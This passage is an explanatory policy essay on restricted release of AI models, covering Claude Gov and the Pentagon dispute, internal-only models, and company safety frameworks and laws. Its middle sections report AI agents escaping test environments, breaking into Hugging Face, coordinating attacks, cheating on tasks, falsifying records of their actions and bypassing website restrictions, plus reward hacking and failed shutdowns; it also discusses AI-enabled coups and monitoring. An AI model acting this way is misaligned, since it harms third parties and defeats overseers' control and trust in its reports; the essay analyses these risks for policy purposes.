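Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says that only people who work in classified environments can use the models, which Anthropic built using feedback from agencies. TechRadar's *Anthropic is building new Claude AI models specifically for US national security* reported that the models "refuse less" when handling classified material. Two months later, Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

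The most detailed public description of Claude Gov comes from a lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares its protections with those of the commercial model:

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trained to follow human values and intentions | Also trained, but refuses less |
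| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
| Usage policy | Standard restrictions | Permits foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |

The Pentagon's usage policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it. After supplying the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, Anthropic could not see prompts, change the model or shut it down.

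Government agencies want their own versions of models because commercial versions can refuse their prompts. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. A disease agency presumably asks many of the questions that biology safeguards are meant to stop.

OpenAI kept more technical control when it agreed in February 2026 to put its models on classified networks. According to CDO Magazine (2026), it runs them in the cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety software. The agreement doesn't cover intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which would need a separate contract. The models may not refuse many requests, though. The Intercept, which sued to obtain the Pentagon's AI contracts, claimed in a headline that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI "Designed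 to Rarely Say No".

Much less is public about which refusals Google and xAI have relaxed. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 both companies, like Anthropic and OpenAI, signed contracts worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". By September 2026 military personnel were using xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT in Maven, Palantir's military system. The Pentagon also offers government-tuned models on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work.

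A government version can be less useful than the public one. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an official's claim that 20 minutes with Claude at home replaced four hours of work on government systems. GenAI.mil had no API, and users couldn't build agents on it.

### When serving a customer also limits a risk

One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether better safety evidence would end the restriction. It would have for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic planned to release similar models widely once its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic set no such condition for Claude Gov, and even perfect classifiers would give it no reason to sell the public a model adapted for intelligence work.

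The motives overlap when a developer removes safeguards for the customer. An agency may have legal authority to attack a foreign network, but a member of the public doesn't, so a developer can defend offering a model that helps with such attacks only if it knows who is using the model.

The reasons for giving a model to the government and for withholding it from the public coincided most clearly with Mythos Preview. News reports cited by the district court indicated that the NSA and NASA began deploying it around April 2026, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies. The NSA presumably wanted the model for the same hacking skills that made Anthropic unwilling to release it. The agency has the expertise to use those skills well, but it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Giving the model to the NSA rather than the public therefore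 kept it from criminals but did not ensure that it would be used defensively.

The NSA is also part of the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic's products a security risk the month before.

### The terms Anthropic refused

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

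Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This argument is about missing safety evidence for one application, and a safety case is limited in the same way. On surveillance, Amodei argued mainly that AI makes possible practices that existing law wasn't written to address. Better test results wouldn't answer that objection, and a more capable model would strengthen it.

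On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the limits. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

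At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to their military work. The Pentagon's formal notice arrived on March 4. That same day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

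### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard one case, and Judge Rita Lin heard the other in California.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A procurement law from 2010 | A supply chain security law from 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the government's measures | April 8: left the label in force |
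| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Over a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Was the process fair? | No | Yes |

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not do this. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, but it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. Lin concluded that the government's only remaining concern was distrust of Anthropic, based mainly on the company's public statements.

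The D.C. Circuit's majority gave the Pentagon much more deference. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation overseas. Those are good reasons to buy from another company but weaker reasons to call one a security risk, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

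Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, defends the label in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The worry is reasonable, but it applies more to limits a supplier might invent during a war than to a written ban on two uses, which the Pentagon had known about for years. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception. If so, the arrangement was unworkable on a battlefield, though Anthropic was offering to loosen its limits.

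On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

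Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had already shifted about 90 percent of its classified work to other models and would shift the rest by the end of the month. Anthropic's victory in California didn't prevent this, because Lin had left the Pentagon free to choose its own suppliers.

### How far a developer can restrict a government

When a developer refuses to sell, as Anthropic did, only its own model becomes unavailable. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Michael later said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. With several suppliers, the Pentagon has less reason to accept any one company's limits.

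A contract can limit use if the developer finds out about violations, but Anthropic had little chance of finding out. Asking how Claude had been used was also risky. After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, Michael cited the conversation as evidence of hostility, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

OpenAI's agreement also prohibits mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and it restricts high-stakes automated decisions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI claimed to have more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. It also asked the Pentagon to offer other companies the same terms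 and opposed the label on Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

OpenAI is better placed than Anthropic was to enforce its limits, because it runs the models in the cloud and controls the safety software. It is less clear whether the limits forbid much. Michael had objected to Anthropic's terms because they would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* notes that critics question whether OpenAI's limits hold up under existing laws and policies. A limit that only repeats the law adds no restriction on the government, so it does not address a developer's concerns about gaps in surveillance law.

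### What secrecy costs

Outsiders found several of the most important problems with the public models. Britain's AI Security Institute jailbroke GPT-5.5, and Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards. Independent researchers without clearances can't test Claude Gov this way. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but outsiders can't verify this.

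The developer also learns less about misuse. If an analyst used Claude Gov to search for information on a political opponent, the monitoring software might record a high risk score, but Anthropic wouldn't see it. Only the government could investigate, and it would have little incentive to publish an embarrassing result. OpenAI improved its safeguards after it found people misusing GPT-3, but Anthropic can't use incidents like this one to do the same.

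Public scrutiny comes late, if at all. The Intercept published the Pentagon's 2025 contracts 14 months after the companies signed them, and only after a lawsuit. Many of the more than 400 pages it received were heavily redacted. Without the dispute, the public might still not know that Anthropic can't see Claude Gov's risk scores.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that evaluators with security clearances can run tests that public evaluators can't. A cleared weapons designer can judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear device would work, and nobody has to publish the answer. The Pentagon and cloud providers already test each new Claude model before deployment, independently and without Anthropic's supervision. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with earlier baselines and human responses.

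This argument is strong for testing models for dangerous knowledge but weak for testing them for misuse by the agency itself. An agency can check whether a model summarizes intercepted calls accurately, but it is poorly placed to judge whether it should be collecting those calls. The government's lawyers also weakened its case when they argued in court that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. Inspectors general, congressional staff or outside experts with clearances could review the tests and incidents without making them public.

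### Does restricted access concentrate power?

Restricting a model gives those who keep access an advantage over everyone else. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most serious version of this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Applied to restricted access, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally, or keeps it illegally, needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials. Those people can refuse.
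2. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of their work, and it will not refuse unless someone has built it to.
3. If only a few leaders or companies have the best AI, nobody else has an equally good tool for detecting or resisting what they do.
4. Secrecy makes it harder to discover that someone has removed a model's refusals or made it secretly loyal to one person.
5. Restricting the most capable models to a government and a few companies therefore makes a coup easier.

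The two uses Anthropic refused to allow closely fit the second premise. Watching a whole population used to require a large staff of informants and analysts, and killing people required soldiers who might disobey.

One objection is that no government has the lead the third premise requires. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview within 23 days, and officials complain that their work systems are worse than the ones they use at home. This objection is convincing for 2026, but it would no longer be if developers kept much stronger models from the public for years while a government used them.

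Another objection is that democracies already give their governments exclusive control of dangerous things, such as nuclear weapons, and rely on courts and elections to prevent abuse. Hegseth added that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't decide how the military operates, and a company with a veto over a government would also be a concentration of power. But the checks on a government partly depend on officials who refuse illegal orders. If the second premise is true, AI could replace those officials, which nuclear weapons can't do, so the comparison fails. The disagreement depends mainly on that premise, which can't be settled yet because today's models are too unreliable.

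The strongest practical objection is that open release could be worse. A model that helps with bioweapons might let a handful of people kill millions, which is also a dangerous concentration of power. But Davidson and his coauthors don't need to recommend open release, because they favor sharing access among several independent institutions. For example, a legislature and the courts could have the same tools as the executive. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks.

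By that standard, the Pentagon's move to several suppliers solves only part of the problem. It prevents any single company from cutting off the military's access, but the same officials decide how to use all the models. Giving congressional investigators a comparable model and access to the usage logs would spread power more than signing a fifth supplier.

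## Models kept inside the company

Every model starts in the narrowest tier, which is open only to staff. By late 2026 many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies' best models could safely leave it. Internal deployment protects well against misuse by outsiders, because a criminal without access can't ask the model for an exploit, but it protects much less against what the model does on its own while working for the company. In 2026 several models got into other organizations' computer systems during training, testing or internal use.

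### The unreleased models of late 2026

Mills reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, November 24, 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

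An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and outside mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. The claims about control are harder to check because the sources are anonymous and describe the tests only in general terms. But Anthropic's alignment lead has expressed concern publicly, writing in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

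Staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some also wanted to stop training new ones, while others thought the control problems were fixable. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Some people favor a compromise in which companies keep their best models in-house and share the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. The mathematical results are already shared in roughly this way, since anyone can read the proofs but only insiders can use the model. This approach helps less when the result itself is dangerous. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography.

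An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility began in training, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

I think Anthropic is right, at least about the fears that Axios describes. Keeping a model internal mostly solves the problem of customers misusing it. It helps less if the danger is that the company can't control the model, because its own staff will still be running it, sometimes with fewer safeguards than a public version would have. One advantage in that case is that a developer can cut an internal model off from the internet without disappointing customers, though neither company did this reliably in the summer of 2026.

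### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and was running them in environments it thought were isolated. The models got out, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

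The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. The test involved several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that the company called "highly persistent".

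Unintended flaws in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assignment. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Falsification is especially worrying for an internal model because its developer may be the only one checking those records.

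Restricting access to the internal model did not protect Hugging Face, a third party in much the same position as someone whose voice a stranger has cloned.

OpenAI gave the investigators unusually good access. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for its experiments.

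The investigation still had important limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said it had noted in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

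METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so a company that kept training in the meantime would do so without knowing the findings.

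### Claude on real websites

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious incidents, some of them on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude submitted sensitive forms when it shouldn't have and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In other cases it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House, and said that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

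Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents, in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that one outside partner had built all the evaluations involved. In the partner's environment, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

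The mistake doesn't fully explain what the models did. In a later assessment, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely and took offensive actions anyway. Anthropic also pointed out that Claude had not coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

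These incidents also show that the staff-only tier is not strictly limited to staff. Before a release, developers often give a model to outside evaluators, who need versions with reduced safeguards to measure its abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by others. The company now asks partners to isolate their test environments, state in each prompt what is off limits, and monitor the model in real time.

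Bystanders also depend on the developer to tell them what happened. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patient records. That month, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, called for a legal duty to notify affected organizations promptly. Such a duty would help only if the developer noticed the incident.

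### Why the models cheated

Anthropic suspects that faults in training contributed to its incidents. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when it passes. If a task is impossible without cheating, or easier to cheat on than to solve, training rewards the model for cheating.

To test this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment supports the company's view that safety has to begin in training, but the attacks were simulated, and Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating was the only cause.

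Faulty training tasks are also common. In April Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt its system for checking them. It found that more than 10 percent of the tasks in use had problems, such as being broken or letting models cheat. Restricting access can't fix this, because the faults affect the model before anyone decides who may use it.

### OpenAI's autumn pause

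OpenAI first slowed model development in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

On September 20 another model got onto the internet. It was practicing research tasks with a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reported.

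OpenAI's safety case for this training assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's report as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach it, and monitoring detected this, but detection did little good because nothing stopped the model afterwards. A better safety case would also have included evidence that the shutdown worked, which OpenAI could have obtained by triggering it in a drill.

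After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause lasted eleven days and ended on October 1. OpenAI planned a new run instead of resuming training of the model that had reached the internet. A pause of this kind, even a short one, stops a company's most valuable research, whereas delaying a release only postpones some of its income.

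In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules that followed. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. The company has three stages for a model, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a review before moving between them. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment. Before staff can use a model more widely, the company tests its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. The company then monitors the model closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

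If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job should now stop automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. This previously took two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system gives the order, and in September the alert alone took up to 15 minutes. An agent can do a lot in that time, so the new limit's usefulness depends on how well monitoring works.

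The review before internal deployment is probably the more important change. Developers have usually focused their safety checks on public release, when their own staff may already have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI had already required an alignment test before it let more of its staff use Astra. However, few laws cover internal use, and Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". A company's eagerness to use a new model for research could bias its judgment of whether the model is ready.

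### Faster research, stolen weights and secrecy

The most valuable internal use of a model may be to help build the next one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, warned that a company could automate more and more of its AI research while outsiders saw little sign of it. A model with harmful goals might then influence its successors, or the company might gain enormous power without anyone else being able to object.

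OpenAI says its agents can already do some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. It also says AI is not yet improving itself without human direction. OpenAI wants to use automated researchers to make later models safer. That could work, but outside evaluators would still struggle to keep up. If an internal model doubles the speed of a company's research, then during a three-month outside evaluation the company will make what used to be six months' progress. By the end, it may be using a much more capable model than the one the evaluators tested.

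Theft of the weights is a more familiar danger. Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some of these barriers now also have to stop the company's own models from breaking out.

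Secrecy makes all these risks harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's staff had wide access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If Anthropic had never planned to release the model, it might not have announced it or published a system card. Banks and software maintainers would then have had less warning of what other companies' models might soon be able to do to their systems.

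Developers have good reasons to keep some details of an unreleased model secret, especially how it works and which flaws it has found. Those reasons don't apply to when staff began using the model, its general level of hacking ability, or how often it has acted outside its instructions. A company could publish that information within a month of first giving the model to its staff, whether or not it intended to sell the model.

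## What company safety frameworks and laws say about limited release

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, and no law or company policy determined when the restriction had to end. Some written rules on limited release exist, however. Developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and newer laws mostly require them to publish and follow these frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

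### When limited release counts as a safeguard

Restricting access is a standard part of company safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies and lists access measures among their shared elements. OpenAI gives access measures the clearest role.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal.

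Before OpenAI releases a High model outside the company, it has to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To show that it has addressed malicious use, it can argue that the model reliably refuses malicious users, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. OpenAI calls the last argument "trust-based access". It needs at least one of these arguments for every plausible route to severe harm, so it can rely on limited release instead of tested refusals if the users are trustworthy enough.

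OpenAI is much vaguer about how it would test trust-based access than about how it would test whether a model refuses reliably. For refusals, it suggests measuring how much effort red teams need to break the model and offering public bounties for jailbreaks. For trust-based access, it lists identity checks, trusted customer relationships and gradual expansion to wider groups as safeguards. The only test it lists is the same gradual expansion, with careful monitoring for abuse. OpenAI would therefore learn whether it had chosen its users well by giving them the model. Testing users this way is acceptable if the worst they could do is send spam, but not if a single attack could be catastrophic.

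Anthropic mostly uses limited access to relax its safeguards for people it trusts. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective July 8) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. A model reaches the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic's protections at that level include classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users. The policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so it didn't apply to Mythos Preview's hacking skills.

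An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in effect from October 2024, had a clearer rule about evidence. A model that reached the relevant danger level had to pass intensive red-teaming before general release, while access controls and monitoring were enough for staff, safety testers and sufficiently trusted users. Anthropic (2026) still explains the reasoning on its policy page. The company planned to judge a partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of its project, and to treat that vetting as a "compensating control" when it loosened other safeguards. The 2026 policy mentions the 2024 rule only in its changelog.

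Anthropic covers hacking more broadly in its Frontier Compliance Framework than in its best-known safety policy. It published the framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. Anthropic says the framework has a tiered system for assessing several risks, including cyber offense.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a "critical capability level" for models that give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, Google reviews a safety case before externally launching a model that reaches such a level. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists staged access as a possible mitigation. Its examples include limiting API access to vetted users and widening access gradually as the developer monitors the model in use.

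### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

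On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

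Anthropic kept two conditional commitments to delay. Both concern what it calls "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. First, if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed until its own measures at least match theirs.

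Neither commitment would cover a model that was dangerous only because it could hack. Oddly, a competitor's progress can end the delay under the first commitment even if Anthropic has learned nothing new about its own model.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The July policy adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety in situations the two commitments don't cover. Outsiders can't hold the company to that as they could have held it to the 2023 promise.

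### Who decides, and how the rules worked for Astra

Company executives make the decision under all three frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve risk assessments and the release plans that depend on them. The officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. If Anthropic's case relies heavily on the claim that it adds little to the risk other developers' models already pose, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

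At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. If the group finds the safeguards insufficient, it can propose different conditions, and a smaller release is an obvious choice. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group. Google also has an internal body review its safety cases.

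OpenAI's strictest rule requires it to halt further development if a model reaches Critical, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Astra was the first model to test this rule. The framework's 2025 text gives examples of safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. It introduced stricter security controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. Eleven days later, OpenAI still described revising its framework as a future step. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad launch on September 3.

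OpenAI can reasonably say that the August controls were the safeguards its rule required, and it had some good evidence. In one experiment, it gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and that Astra never did. But the company wrote the standard after it suspected that the model had crossed the threshold, and then decided for itself that the model met it. OpenAI published results on Astra's behavior and safeguards, but no comparable evidence about the small group of testers who would get access to its advanced cyber skills first.

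### Does a limited release count as deployment?

A developer's duties often depend on how a framework or law defines "deployment". If the definition excludes giving a model to 50 selected companies, a rule about deployment won't apply to most of the limited releases since GPT-2.

The EU AI Act's main duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business, even for free. The Act sets no minimum number of customers. Purely internal use usually doesn't count, unless it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

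California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), it was the first state law to make large AI developers publish details of how they prevent public safety risks. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Use by the developer's own staff isn't deployment either, but a large developer's framework must cover the catastrophic risks of internal use. The developer must also regularly send summaries of its assessments of those risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

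New York came closer to regulating the release decision. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The final law, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition and largely follows California's approach, but it sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting safety incidents, at 72 hours.

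The table applies each text to three kinds of limited release.

| Text | 50 companies | A government | The developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Unclear, because regular risk reports cover "publicly deployed" models | Unclear, for the same reason | Only if the model poses significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than earlier ones |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, as external deployment | Yes, as external deployment | Yes for agents that substantially advance the frontier; Critical models need safeguards even in development |
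| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Not a public deployment if Google considers the release low-risk | Same as for companies | Large-scale use, at certain capability levels |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, if Google, OpenAI or another developer supplies any of them in the EU | Yes for an EU agency, except for systems used only for defense or national security | Usually no |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, unless access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same as for companies | No, but the developer must assess and report the risks |
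| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California |

Anthropic's policy doesn't clearly cover some limited releases. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analyzed publicly. It must also analyze a significantly more capable model when it deploys that model publicly. But a release to 50 partners isn't clearly public, and the rule for internal models doesn't apply if the model's main danger is hacking. Anthropic published a detailed system card for Mythos Preview anyway, but the current policy wouldn't clearly require one for a similar model.

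### Fifty companies and an untested classifier

Suppose a developer's model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. The developer has built a classifier to block attacks, but nobody outside the company has tested it. The developer offers the model to 50 companies that maintain important software, ten of them in the EU.

If the developer were Anthropic, its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't set a cybersecurity standard for the model to meet. The Responsible Scaling Officer would review the partnership contracts if they were major, and the company would assess cyber risk under its separate compliance framework. The policy's conditional promises to delay wouldn't apply unless the model could also automate AI research.

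OpenAI would have to write a report on its safeguards, because this is an external deployment. It couldn't rely on the classifier, but it could argue that 50 vetted companies won't launch catastrophic attacks. That argument doesn't cover someone who steals a login from one of them, so OpenAI would need good monitoring too. Mythos Preview was exposed in a similar way, through a contractor's environment. OpenAI would also have to consider what the model might do without a malicious user. If the model were Critical, OpenAI would have to settle on adequate safeguards before continuing development, whoever its customers were.

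Google would have to decide whether this release was low-risk. Choosing reputable partners is a reason to call it low-risk, but the model's dangerous cyber capability and untested classifier are a strong reason not to. If Google treated the release as an ordinary external launch, it would need an adequate safety case first.

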